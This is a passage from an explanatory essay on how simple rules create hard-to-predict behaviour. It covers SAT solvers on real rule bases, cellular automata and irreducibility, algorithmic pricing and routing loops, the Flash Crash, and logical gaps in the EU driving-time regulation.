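3. With the €7 item, they are 0, 7 and 8. (8 + 7 is too much.)
4. With the €6 item, they are 0, 6, 7, 8 and 13.

The list now includes €13, exactly half the total. One partner gets the items worth €7 and €6, and the other gets those worth €8 and €5.

The program needs fewer steps because it treats all divisions with the same total as one. For the couple with 1,000 items, the list has at most 500,001 entries, one for each whole euro from €0 to €500,000. The program goes through the list once for each item, which takes about 500 million simple steps. If it records which item first produced each total, it can also work backwards from the best total to find the division that produces it.

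The official's job is often even easier. If the two shares differ by at most one euro, she only has to add up both sides, because no other division of whole-euro values could be more equal. Such a division usually exists when there are 1,000 items of modest value.

Joosten and Montoya García consider the objection that a cleverer method might exist. They reply that for many problems like this one, it can be proved that no method is much better than checking every possibility, and that for others this is only conjectured. Nobody has proved it for dividing goods. A method known since the 1970s needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even when the values can be any size, but that is still far too many to carry out in practice.

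Dynamic programming becomes impractical when the values have many digits. Values in cents make the list 100 times as long, which means 50 billion steps and is still feasible. But each further digit multiplies the work by ten, and with 300-digit values the list would be about as long as the list of divisions. Household items don't need such long values, so additional legal conditions are a more realistic problem. If the couple can also name sets of three items that must not all go to the same partner, even finding out whether any permitted division exists is NP-hard, whatever the items are worth. Dividing an estate equally is also NP-hard if the number of heirs can grow along with the number of items, even when all the values are small.

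The divorce law therefore shows how a harmless-looking sentence in a statute can contain an NP-hard problem, but it is a poor example of an infeasible problem. Counting the possibilities shows only that checking them all won't work.

### How well solvers do on real rule sets

Most satisfiability programs, known as solvers, guess the answer to one condition, work out everything that follows, and then guess again. When they reach a contradiction, they trace which guesses caused it, add a requirement that forbids that combination, and back up. A single added requirement can eliminate billions of cases without the solver checking each one. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that solvers using this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, routinely handle industrial problems with millions of conditions.

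The closest evidence on rule bases comes from configuration rules, such as "A requires B" or "A excludes B", which state which options of a product can go together. In *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy*, Liang, Czarnecki and colleagues (2015) tested 15 real sets of such rules, including three for the core of the Linux operating system. The sets had between 544 and about 62,000 yes-or-no variables. An ordinary solver took little more than a second to find a valid configuration for the hardest set, and switching off three of the solver's four main techniques didn't slow it down significantly.

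Liang and colleagues also explained why the solver rarely had to back up. At most points in the search, most of the open variables could still be either true or false, so the solver was unlikely to guess wrong. They attribute this to the rules' purpose of offering customers many different products. One set of rules with 11,254 variables had about 2¹³⁸⁸ valid configurations.

Small rule sets can also be very hard to solve, so the size of a rule set is a bad guide to its difficulty. Researchers built hard examples by taking random satisfiability problems of a kind known to be difficult and making each condition an optional feature of an imaginary product.

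Eligibility rules may be harder to analyze than product options. A statute is meant to exclude people, and a maintainer who wants to confirm that two rules never conflict must prove that no case triggers a conflict. Having many valid configurations doesn't make that proof easier. Counting valid configurations is also harder than finding one. When Liang and colleagues tried to count them all, the program finished for only 10 of the 15 rule sets, and for none of the three Linux sets. The equivalent for a benefits agency would be counting how many kinds of applicant an amendment affects. Counting the affected current claimants is much easier, because the agency can run the old and new rules on every file.

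Competition results indicate the solvers' limits, because the organisers look for challenging problems. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report that the best solver running on a single processor core solved 327 of 400 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The best parallel solver solved 337, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

The research group SAtRes reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that in 2026 the single-core winner solved 276 problems, the 32-core winner solved 300, and an 800-core solver solved 301. The 800-core solver solved just one more problem than the 32-core winner, although even its shorter limit of 200 seconds per problem allowed it up to five times as much processor time. These totals can't be compared with 2025's because the problems were different.

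AI systems now write solvers as well, and NP-hardness limits those solvers too. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes solvers that an AI system developed using the SAT Competition's 2024 problems. In the researchers' own runs, these solvers beat the human-engineered winners on the 2025 problems. The competition's 2026 rules, in *Competition Tracks*, set up separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers.

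### Small formulas that standard solvers cannot handle

Some very small problems can't be solved in practice by solvers that handle millions of conditions in other problems. For example, a form might have 50 yes-or-no questions, with one group of requirements that together allow only an odd number of yes answers and another that allow only an even number. A person sees immediately that no set of answers can meet both.

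Each group of requirements encodes its total indirectly, as a running tally of whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even, and the two groups go through the questions in different orders. In *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL*, Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024) proved that if the order is random, the shortest resolution proof of the contradiction is almost certain to grow exponentially with the number of questions. Resolution is the form of reasoning that standard solvers rely on. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) reports that a leading solver, CaDiCaL, could not get beyond 50 questions, at which point the formula has only 148 variables.

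Chew and colleagues also tried a solver that treats odd-or-even requirements as equations and solves them by ordinary algebra. It solved all their examples of this puzzle within a few seconds, so the obstacle is the form of reasoning. Such requirements are common in cryptography but would be strange in a benefits statute, so the example is useful here mainly because it shows that a question may still be feasible when one solver fails on it.

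Real problems can behave just as unevenly. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 766 circuits from a collection used to test hardware-checking tools. For each circuit, they generated up to 100 formulas to test whether it can first go wrong after one step, two steps, and so on. They ran a simplified version of CaDiCaL and measured how its running time grew with the size of the formula. Growth was linear for 333 circuits, faster but still polynomial for 268, and exponential for 148. They couldn't classify the other 17. They based these labels on curves fitted to a limited range of sizes, so the labels don't prove how running time would grow beyond that range.

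The easy circuits had no obvious difference in form from the hard ones. For one circuit, running time grew exponentially when the number of steps was odd and linearly when it was even. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the parts in formulas from the linear group, the answers stayed the same, but the solver took 738% longer on average.

### Predicting the cost for one rule base

Because conflict checking is NP-hard, no vendor can supply a checker that is both correct and fast on every rule base its customers might write, unless P equals NP. This result doesn't predict how long checking an agency's current rule base will take. It describes how the worst-case checking time grows as rule bases get larger, while a particular rule base has a fixed size and may be nothing like the worst case.

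Sometimes the hard cases of a problem are all ones that nobody needs to solve. Müller and Joosten give the example of checking whether every possible run of a machine obeys a rule about time. This problem is hard even by the standards of NP-complete problems. But the running time of a standard method grows exponentially only with the length of the rule, and roughly in proportion to the size of the machine. Since engineers typically check short rules on large machines, Müller and Joosten call the hardness result "largely irrelevant".

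Dividing a rule base into modules may help people read it, but it doesn't guarantee that a solver will be fast. A modular rule base would probably have community structure, meaning that its conditions fall into clusters with few links between them. Solvers are widely thought to do well on problems with this structure, but Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that problems with good community structure are still NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues also found plenty of community structure in both their easy and hard circuits.

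Zhang and colleagues had more success with a measure of how compactly a solver can summarise what it has learned about one part of a problem before moving on to the next. The measure distinguished well between their linear and exponential circuits. However, finding a compact set of summaries is itself NP-hard, so the measure isn't a quick test to run before solving. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no rigorous account of which real problems are tractable.

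Rule writers can restrict their rules so that checking satisfiability is guaranteed to take only polynomial time. As Liang and colleagues note, this holds if every requirement has at most two options. It also holds if the rules have the form "if A and B, then C" and contain no negative conditions. Real rule sets seldom stay within such limits. Statutes are full of exceptions, and one like "unless the applicant has a disability" is enough to add a negative condition.

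Without a guarantee, the practical course is to run a solver and see what happens. If it finds a conflict, the maintainer gets an example that she can check by hand. If it finds none, it can supply a proof for a separate program to check, as the competition's main track requires. She can then rely on the answer without trusting the solver, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to read, so she might not know why two rules never conflict. In 2025, Codel and colleagues reported memory problems, partly because some proofs were so big.

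If the solver runs out of time, she learns nothing about her rules. She can try another solver or narrow the question to fewer rules, and either may work. She will also have to run the check again after every amendment, and a quick answer this year doesn't guarantee a quick one next year.

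## Simulations and incidents in which simple rules produce complex behaviour

When no solver can answer a question about a set of rules, people can still run the rules and observe the result. For some systems, this may be the only way to learn how they behave, even for someone who knows every rule. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) bases a definition on this idea. It distinguishes the states of a system's parts from facts about the whole, such as whether a pattern keeps growing. A fact about the whole is *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time until the fact appears.

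Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell in its grid is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three. A square of four live cells never changes, as anyone can confirm by counting neighbours. The R pentomino has only five live cells, but it grows irregularly, throws off small moving patterns called gliders, and settles down only after 1,103 steps. Bedau knew of no way to find this out except by running the pattern.

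### Emergence and surprise

Behaviour can surprise people without being weakly emergent. The people who wrote the heating supplement might be surprised that swapping two rules costs Ada her money, but they could have worked out exactly which pensioners the swap affects by comparing the conditions of the award rule and the savings rule, without running the engine. Someone who has watched the R pentomino many times knows how it ends, but that knowledge doesn't create a shortcut for deriving the ending. Bedau stresses that his definition is about which derivations exist, whatever anyone knows, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps of the simulation to derive weakly emergent behaviour.

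The definition sets a high standard of proof because it requires that no shortcut exists. Bedau's evidence about the R pentomino is only that nobody has found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection from the philosopher Wilson and others that weak emergence can describe only the limits of our knowledge, not the system itself.

Simulation also gives only partial understanding. Bedau concedes that a derivation of this kind can be too detailed for anyone to grasp. A person who runs the R pentomino learns that it stops growing, but not what would happen if one cell were moved. Many runs can reveal general patterns. For example, most random starting grids soon produce a glider, and an observer can measure how often. A benefits agency that runs its new rules on last year's claims gains the same kind of knowledge, which helps it plan a budget but is limited to the cases it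 ran.

### Rule 110

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all update at once according to the same local rule. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row of 0s and 1s, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Researchers number them by writing out the eight results, from the one for 111 down to the one for 000, and reading them as a binary number. The results for Rule 110 are 01101110, which is binary for 110. In words, the rule comes to two instructions:

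- A 0 becomes 1 if the cell on its right is 1.
- A 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides of it are 1.

All other cells stay as they are. If we start with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else, the first eight rows are:

```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

Some facts about this pattern can be worked out without simulating it. The leftmost 1 always has a 0 on its left, which becomes 1, so the pattern grows by one cell to the left at every step. The rightmost 1 has a 0 on its right, so it never changes. After a million steps, the pattern will therefore be 1,000,001 cells wide, with a 1 at each end. The cells in between are in no obvious order, and the direct way to find the value of one is to work out the rows above it.

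Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given the right starting row. Some questions about the long-term behaviour of Rule 110 are therefore undecidable. Cook's construction uses patterns that keep their shape as they move along the row and change in definite ways when they collide. He arranged the collisions so that they carry out a string-rewriting procedure of the kind that Post studied. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, notes that finding the right starting row for a given computation is possible in principle but extremely hard.

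### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram draws a much broader conclusion from automata like this one. He calls a system *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its behaviour without going through about as many steps as the system itself takes. He argues that such systems are very common in nature, and suspects that even trains of human thought are often irreducible.

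Tabatabaei Ghomi uses bacterial growth as an example of a reducible process. Each bacterium splits in two every generation, and none dies. A program that starts with one bacterium and adds one for every bacterium present needs 1,048,575 additions to reach the 20th generation. A program that doubles the total each time needs 20 steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the answer even faster. An irreducible process would have no such shortcut.

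His main complaint is that Wolfram never defined "as many steps" precisely or proved the claim. Tabatabaei Ghomi tries several ways of making it exact:

- It could mean that the halting theorem applies to the system. But, as with other undecidable questions, different methods might each cover many cases.
- It could mean that no other method's running time grows more slowly. But that is a statement about very long runs, and over a shorter period another program may still finish first.
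- It could mean that exact prediction is NP-hard. Even then, a good approximation may be quick to compute.

He concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover every case, extend over unlimited time, or be perfectly precise. Scientists don't hold their predictions to such standards, and a weather forecast can be useful even when it is half a degree off.

Part of this reply is weaker for decisions about people. Ada needs to know whether she will get the heating supplement, so an approximately right answer isn't enough. The point about time is stronger, because the supplement stops within four cycles and its maintainers never need to know what it would do after a million.

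### Predicting a blurred picture

Physicists can predict the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether cellular automata can also be predicted without following every cell. They divided the row of cells into blocks of a fixed size and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards detail. They then looked for a new rule that works on these symbols alone. Running the original automaton and then replacing the blocks with symbols had to give exactly the same row as replacing the blocks first and then running the new rule.

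Grouping cells into blocks works most clearly for Rule 146, a cellular automaton whose patterns look random. Each block of three cells is written as 1 if all three cells are 1, and as 0 otherwise. The row of blocks follows Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Each unbroken run of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end in every step, so we can tell at once that a run of 99 will vanish after 50 steps of Rule 128, which correspond to 150 steps of Rule 146. The method can't predict anything smaller than a block.

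Israeli and Goldenfeld found a blurred version for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They didn't know whether the search failed for the other 16 because it needed more computing power or for a deeper reason. In a later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that almost all cellular automata have a blurred version if the blocks of cells are large enough.

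The result for Rule 110 is much weaker. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, it was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible, so it was the most important test. With blocks of six cells, they could merge the 64 possible blocks into 63 symbols, which barely simplifies the system. With blocks of five, they wrote 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for every other block, and the blurred row became all 0s after one step. This prediction is correct, but it means only that Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010.

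That can be proved by hand. Suppose one step produced 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 in five neighbouring cells. Before the step, the middle cell was either a 0 with a 0 on its right, or a 1 between two 1s.

1. In the first case, the fourth cell was 0 and became 1, so the fifth cell must have been 1. But the fifth cell had a 0 on its left, so it would have stayed 1, and it is supposed to have become 0.
2. In the second case, the second and third cells were both 1. The second cell stayed 1, so the first must have been 0. But a 0 with a 1 on its right becomes 1, and the first cell is supposed to be 0.

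Israeli and Goldenfeld describe this prediction as "however trivial". *Prediction* (2010) overstates their result by reporting that their method makes Rule 110 "relatively simple and predictable". They showed that irreducibility doesn't prevent every prediction. A proof that one outcome never occurs is a trivial description of Rule 110, but it is important when that outcome is a stranger gaining access to medical records.

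A coarse prediction is also more useful to some people than to others. A finance ministry can estimate next year's total spending from broad categories of claimant, but an individual claimant needs a more detailed prediction because the details the ministry leaves out may decide her case.

Wolfram explains that engineers rarely encounter irreducible behaviour because they start from the behaviour they want, and to get it reliably they have to restrict themselves to systems they can predict. This explanation depends on somebody designing the whole system, but often several people each write their own rules and nobody designs the combination.

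### A book about flies for $23,698,655.93

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen reloaded the page day after day until he worked out what the sellers were doing.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If P is bordeebook's price at the start of a round, the new prices are:

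- profnath: 0.9983 × P
- bordeebook: 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.268429 × P

Each round therefore raised the price by almost 27%, and after n rounds it was 1.268429ⁿ times the starting price. Nobody recorded the starting prices, but from $35 they would pass $23.7 million in the 57th round, after about eight weeks.

The formula fits the recorded prices closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. Applying the formula to that price for two rounds gives a result within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw, and eight more rounds give one within $50 of the peak.

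Each rule makes sense on its own. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its good reviews to attract buyers. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy it from another seller first, so it needed a margin. Both prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had added a margin of only 0.1%, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

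A more common type of pricing rule wouldn't have prevented the spiral. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers can have software keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'. If profnath had done this, the prices would still have risen without limit from any starting price above about $4.70.

The price spiral was not emergent by Bedau's definition, because the formula gives the final price without anyone simulating all 57 rounds. Each seller could easily have understood its own rule. The sellers needed to know each other's rules or look at the prices, from which Eisen worked out both rules in a few days. They did not need a better theory of complex systems. A maximum price would also have stopped the spiral, even if nobody had understood it. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's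 copy cost $106.23. The other seller's program then set its price at $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much.

### Routing policies that never settle

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, such as those of telephone companies and universities. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which destinations it can reach and by what route. It chooses among the routes it receives by its own policy, which can put cost or a business relationship ahead of distance. Whenever it switches routes, it sends an update to its neighbours, which may then switch routes too.

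*An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (Griffin and Wilfong, 1999) gives an example of three networks, A, B and C, that can never settle on stable routes. Each has a direct link to the same destination, but is configured to go through one neighbour instead whenever that neighbour is using its own direct link. The preferred neighbour is B for A, C for B, and A for C.

No arrangement of routes is stable, so A, B and C keep sending each other updates forever. If A uses its direct link, C goes through A. B then can't use its preferred route through C, so it uses its own direct link, and A switches to its preferred route through B. Now C can't use its preferred route through A, so it uses its direct link, and B switches to going through C. A loses its route through B and returns to its direct link, which starts the cycle again.

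Benefit rules could form the same kind of loop. A council might pay a hardship grant to anyone who doesn't get the heating supplement, while the heating office pays the supplement to anyone who gets the grant. A claimant who has neither receives the grant, which entitles her to the supplement. The supplement ends her grant, losing the grant ends her supplement, and the cycle begins again. An official who read both rules would notice this within minutes, but staff in each office may never have read the other's rules.

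Griffin and Wilfong also describe an invented system that works well until one link fails. Three networks reach a popular website through a fast fourth network, and each has a backup policy in case its own link to the fast network fails. One administrator has heard that the fast network may change its identifying number, so he writes a wildcard into his policy instead of the number, not knowing that the wildcard also matches another route. The administrators of a second network have been too busy to update a backup policy they have never used. When the link between the fast network and the website fails, the backup policies form the loop of A, B and C. Testing the system while all its links worked would not have revealed the problem.

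Routing has finitely many possible states in this model, so whether a stable arrangement exists is decidable. But Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) proved in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* that the question is NP-complete. They translated satisfiability problems into routing problems. Each yes-or-no variable becomes a pair of networks that each prefer to route through the other, so the pair has two stable arrangements, one for yes and one for no. Each requirement becomes an unstable loop that settles only if one of the requirement's options holds.

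They also found that stability is guaranteed if the policies contain no *dispute wheel*, a circle of networks in which each one ranks a route through the next at least as high as its own route. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable arrangement, the networks always reach it, and they will still reach a stable one after any set of links fails. Networks that simply choose the route through the fewest other networks meet this condition. The condition is stricter than necessary, because some systems with a dispute wheel are also stable.

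Networks could therefore avoid endless oscillation by agreeing on limits to their policies. Checking existing policies is harder, partly because of the worst-case computing time and partly because networks didn't widely share their policies in 2002. When a route keeps changing, an administrator may not be able to tell whether the cause is a policy conflict or a faulty router. In 1999, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no real instability caused by a policy conflict, and in 2002 it was still unknown whether there had been any. Traffic may still arrive when a route is unstable. Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong (2013), in *Routing regardless of Network Stability*, point out that analyses of stability ignore the data packets, and they built a model to study delivery separately.

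In the three-network example, anyone who sees all the policies can predict the oscillation with a short argument, so it isn't irreducible. Nobody sees all the policies for the whole internet, and even with complete information, a shortcut for predicting its behaviour may be impractical to find.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered much of the loss. It closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Nearly five months later, the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

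They concluded that the trigger was a single large sale of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's summary, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to protect an existing investment in shares, and used a program with a simple rule. Every minute, the program offered contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished within 20 minutes.

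A rule like this looks cautious because it sells slowly in a quiet market, but it also sells faster when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, since this raises trading volume. According to the staffs, high-frequency trading firms did this. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would offer 900 in the next. If rapid reselling raised the figure to 40,000, it would offer 3,600, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

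A simplified calculation shows when this could spiral. The seller's rule adds only nine contracts for every 100 traded, so it can't cause a spiral alone. Those nine would have to change hands more than 11 times each within the minute to produce over 100 new trades. As with the book prices, the outcome depends on whether a product is greater than 1. Here the product is 0.09 multiplied by the number of times each added contract changes hands. That number depends on the other traders, and the seller had no way of looking it up. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that some 250 firms traded E-minis between 2pm and 3pm that day.

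CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the staffs' explanation from the start, objecting that the sale was a small part of the trading at the time and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising again. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. The 2010 report had not identified him. The two commissions took no view on their staffs' findings, according to the report's title page.

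The large sale may therefore have been one cause among several. Either way, the crash isn't evidence of irreducibility. To show irreducibility, someone would have to collect every rule in use that afternoon and then establish that no shortcut could predict the result. No one had the rules, and people rather than programs made some of the decisions. Eisen needed a few days to explain the behaviour of two sellers, while the regulators needed months to explain an afternoon with hundreds of firms, and their explanation remained in dispute.

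No single owner could have corrected the combined system either, whereas the trading firm Knight Capital at least owned the software that failed in 2012. Stopping the fall took much less knowledge than explaining it. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

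## A logical analysis of one rule set: the European driving-time regulation

The European rules on how long truck and bus drivers may drive are much easier to study than the rules in use on the afternoon of the Flash Crash, which nobody had in full. They are public, come from a single legislature, and are mostly limits in hours and minutes. If people can ever fully understand a system from its written rules, they should be able to do so here.

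The European Union adopted Regulation 561/2006 in March 2006 to keep exhausted drivers off the road. Its main requirements are:

- **Breaks:** a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving (Article 7).
- **Daily driving:** at most nine hours, or ten hours up to twice a week (Article 6.1).
- **Weekly driving:** at most 56 hours, and at most 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks (Articles 6.2 and 6.3).
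- **Daily rest:** 11 hours, or sometimes a reduced rest of nine.
- **Weekly rest:** 45 hours, or a reduced rest of at least 24, in which case the driver has to make up the missing hours later (Article 8.6).

The tachograph, a recording device in the vehicle, records when the driver is driving, resting or doing other work. Software then checks the record against the regulation, and drivers can get substantial fines as a result. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) calls the regulation a computational law, meaning a law that software is supposed to enforce, and cites court cases about tachograph calculations in Spain, France and Germany.

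Joosten and other logicians in Barcelona have been translating the regulation into formal logic since at least 2018. This work exposes gaps that a reader could skip over, because the translator has to decide what each unclear phrase means in every case. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018) disclose in *When logic lays down the law* that their funding came from Formal Vindications, a company that develops legal software for road transport. The group therefore has a commercial reason to find fault with the regulation, but anyone can check their examples against its articles.

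### A ten-hour drive across Sunday midnight

Article 6.1 allows a ten-hour driving day "not more than twice during the week". The regulation defines a week as the start of Monday to the end of Sunday. But a driver's day runs from one daily rest to the next, so it can begin in one week and end in another.

Suppose a driver drives ten hours on Tuesday and ten on Thursday, then sets off at 6 p.m. on Sunday and finishes at 6 a.m. on Monday, after another ten hours of driving. She has broken the law if that shift belongs to the old week, because it is her third long day, but not if it belongs to the new week, where it is her first. Joosten and Montoya García point out that the regulation doesn't determine which week it belongs to. This is *underspecification*, a gap in a rule's text that leaves some cases without a determined answer.

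Programs that read tachographs fill this gap in different ways. According to Müller and Joosten, one product, Police Controller, lets its user either fix the choice or have the program pick whichever allocation gives the lowest fine. Their own formal version always assigns the night to the week that starts on the Monday. The driver could get a fine from an officer who uses one program and none from an officer who uses another. An engineer who knows a program's code can predict its answer, but nobody can work out from the regulation which answer is legally correct. Jespersen and colleagues object that programmers end up making this decision instead of legislators.

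Tidier logic alone would not have prevented this. Jespersen and colleagues also complain that Article 6.1 first forbids driving more than nine hours and then permits it. They suggest a consistent version, in which daily driving must never exceed ten hours and may exceed nine at most twice a week. This is clearer, but it still doesn't assign the Sunday night to a week. Somebody had to think of a driver who works through Sunday midnight to close that gap.

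### Other faults in the wording

Some of the faults the group found are harmless. Article 7 lets drivers split the 45-minute break into breaks of 15 and 30 minutes if they also comply with the article's first paragraph, which requires an uninterrupted break. A driver who splits the break cannot meet that condition, so everyone ignores it.

Article 8.2 requires that a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours of the end of the last rest. Read literally, this means the new rest must end within those 24 hours. A weekly rest is too long to fit, so a driver could never extend a daily rest into a weekly one, which another paragraph expressly allows. Jespersen and colleagues conclude that the rest only has to begin within the 24 hours. They note that the Portuguese translation avoids the problem by requiring the driver to take a rest in that time, which shows that official translations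 of a law can differ in their logic.

Another gap, which could matter more, is in the definition of daily driving time. The regulation defines it as the driving between two daily rests, or between a daily rest and a weekly one, but doesn't mention driving between two weekly rests. Joosten and Montoya García conclude that someone who works for just one day between two weekly rests could legally drive for 13.5 hours. They list only two stints of four and a half hours, though that total requires three. Their conclusion also depends on reading the definitions so that a daily rest stops being one when a driver extends it into a weekly rest, and a court could reject that reading.

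### Four and a half hours of driving that take nine hours

A rule can also be clear yet defeat its own purpose. Article 7 counts minutes of driving, so taken alone it would allow a driver to alternate one minute of driving with one minute of rest for nine hours, accumulating only four and a half hours of driving. A later regulation, 2016/799, prevents this by counting any minute between two minutes of driving as driving.

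Joosten and Montoya García found a pattern that this additional rule doesn't catch. A driver drives for one minute, stops for two, and drives for one more. Neither stopped minute has driving on both sides, so both count as rest. If she repeats the pattern 135 times, she drives for 135 × 2 = 270 minutes, or exactly four and a half hours. The whole sequence takes 135 × 4 = 540 minutes, or nine hours. She has complied with Article 7 without ever resting for more than two minutes at a time.

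Joosten and Montoya García admit that the pattern is artificial, and it is hard to imagine a company planning such a shift. But it shows that the additional rule excluded one absurd pattern and left a very similar one legal. Müller and Joosten expect such cases to be generally easy to construct. Part of the difficulty is that a tachograph detects only movement. It can't distinguish a driver who has got out to stretch her legs from one stuck in a traffic jam, although only the first is resting in the sense that matters for safety.

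### Five hours that count as rest or as driving

Tachographs record activity second by second, but the driving limits apply to whole minutes, so Regulation 2016/799 prescribes how to convert seconds into minutes. A minute counts as driving if the minutes before and after it are both driving. Otherwise, it counts as the activity with the longest unbroken run within it, or the later one if there is a tie.

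The result can depend on when each minute starts. The regulations prescribe UTC, the international time standard, which includes occasional leap seconds to keep clocks aligned with the Earth's rotation. Joosten and Montoya García reported in 2024 that all tachographs instead used UNIX time, a computing standard that ignores leap seconds. They put the difference at 27 seconds.

They describe an artificial five-hour pattern that counts entirely as rest under UNIX time and entirely as driving under UTC. One way to produce it is to alternate 30 seconds of driving with 30 seconds of standing still. If each minute on the tachograph's clock contains 15 seconds of driving, a 30-second stop and 15 more seconds of driving, the stop is the longest run, so every minute counts as rest. If each minute starts 27 seconds later, it contains 18 seconds of one stop, 30 seconds of driving and 12 seconds of the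 next stop. Driving is now the longest run, so every minute counts as driving. The truck moves for two and a half hours in both cases, but the driver is recorded as having either rested for five hours or exceeded the driving limit by half an hour.

This shows how large the discrepancy can get, but not how large it usually is. In a footnote, Joosten and Montoya García cite an earlier study by the group that found differences of around 8% in real recorded driving time, but they don't say whether this is typical or extreme. On a nine-hour day, 8% is about 43 minutes, which could make a legal day illegal. *To drive or not to drive* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021) also reports that the prescribed conversion is highly sensitive to small variations in the data.

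The text is clear about which clock to use, so the devices were at fault in this case. But the sensitivity comes from the conversion rule and would remain if every tachograph switched to UTC. Two drivers who followed the same 30-second pattern, one starting half a minute after the other, could still get different results if their stops and starts fell differently within the minute.

### Debts of rest from long ago

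Under Article 8.6, a driver who takes a reduced weekly rest must make up the missing hours in one block before the end of the third week after the week of the reduced rest. The article also forbids reduced rests in two consecutive weeks. Jespersen and colleagues use these two rules to construct records that are illegal only because of something that happened long before.

Suppose a driver's weekly rests over six weeks last 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours, and her nightly rests contain no spare time. Any compensation for lost rest then has to come from a weekly rest.

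1. Week 1 is one hour short, and she has to repay that hour by the end of week 4.
2. Week 2 can't supply it. Using one of its 45 hours would leave 44, and weeks 1 and 2 would both be reduced.
3. Week 4 can't supply it either, because week 5 is already a reduced week.
4. Week 3 can, but it then has only 44 hours left for its own rest. It owes an hour in turn, due by the end of week 6.
5. Weeks 4 and 6 are both next to week 5, so neither can become a reduced week. Week 5 is already at the 24-hour minimum. Nothing can repay the hour, so the record is illegal.

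An inspector who sees only weeks 2 to 6 will find nothing wrong, because the driver still has time to make up the 21 hours of rest she missed in week 5. Adding more weeks with 45-hour rests in the middle can move the shortfall from week 1 forward indefinitely, two or three weeks at a time, and the record is still illegal. The group calls this *non-locality*, meaning that judging the latest week may require records from arbitrarily far back. Jespersen and colleagues note that companies may delete tachograph records after a year, so the evidence of a violation can disappear before anyone could detect it.

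The rule on rests that span two weeks has a similar effect. Such a rest may count towards either week, but not both. Suppose a driver's only weekly rest in one week starts at noon on Sunday and lasts until the following Saturday. It has to count towards the first week, so the second week has no weekly rest, and he can be fined for a week he spent almost entirely resting. If he starts another long rest on the second Sunday, it can count towards the second week, but the third week then needs a rest of its own.

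In practice, the chain of debts is easily broken. Article 8.7 lets drivers attach the compensatory rest to any other rest of at least nine hours, so one night's rest with an extra hour is enough to clear the debt. Few drivers are likely to go months without such a night.

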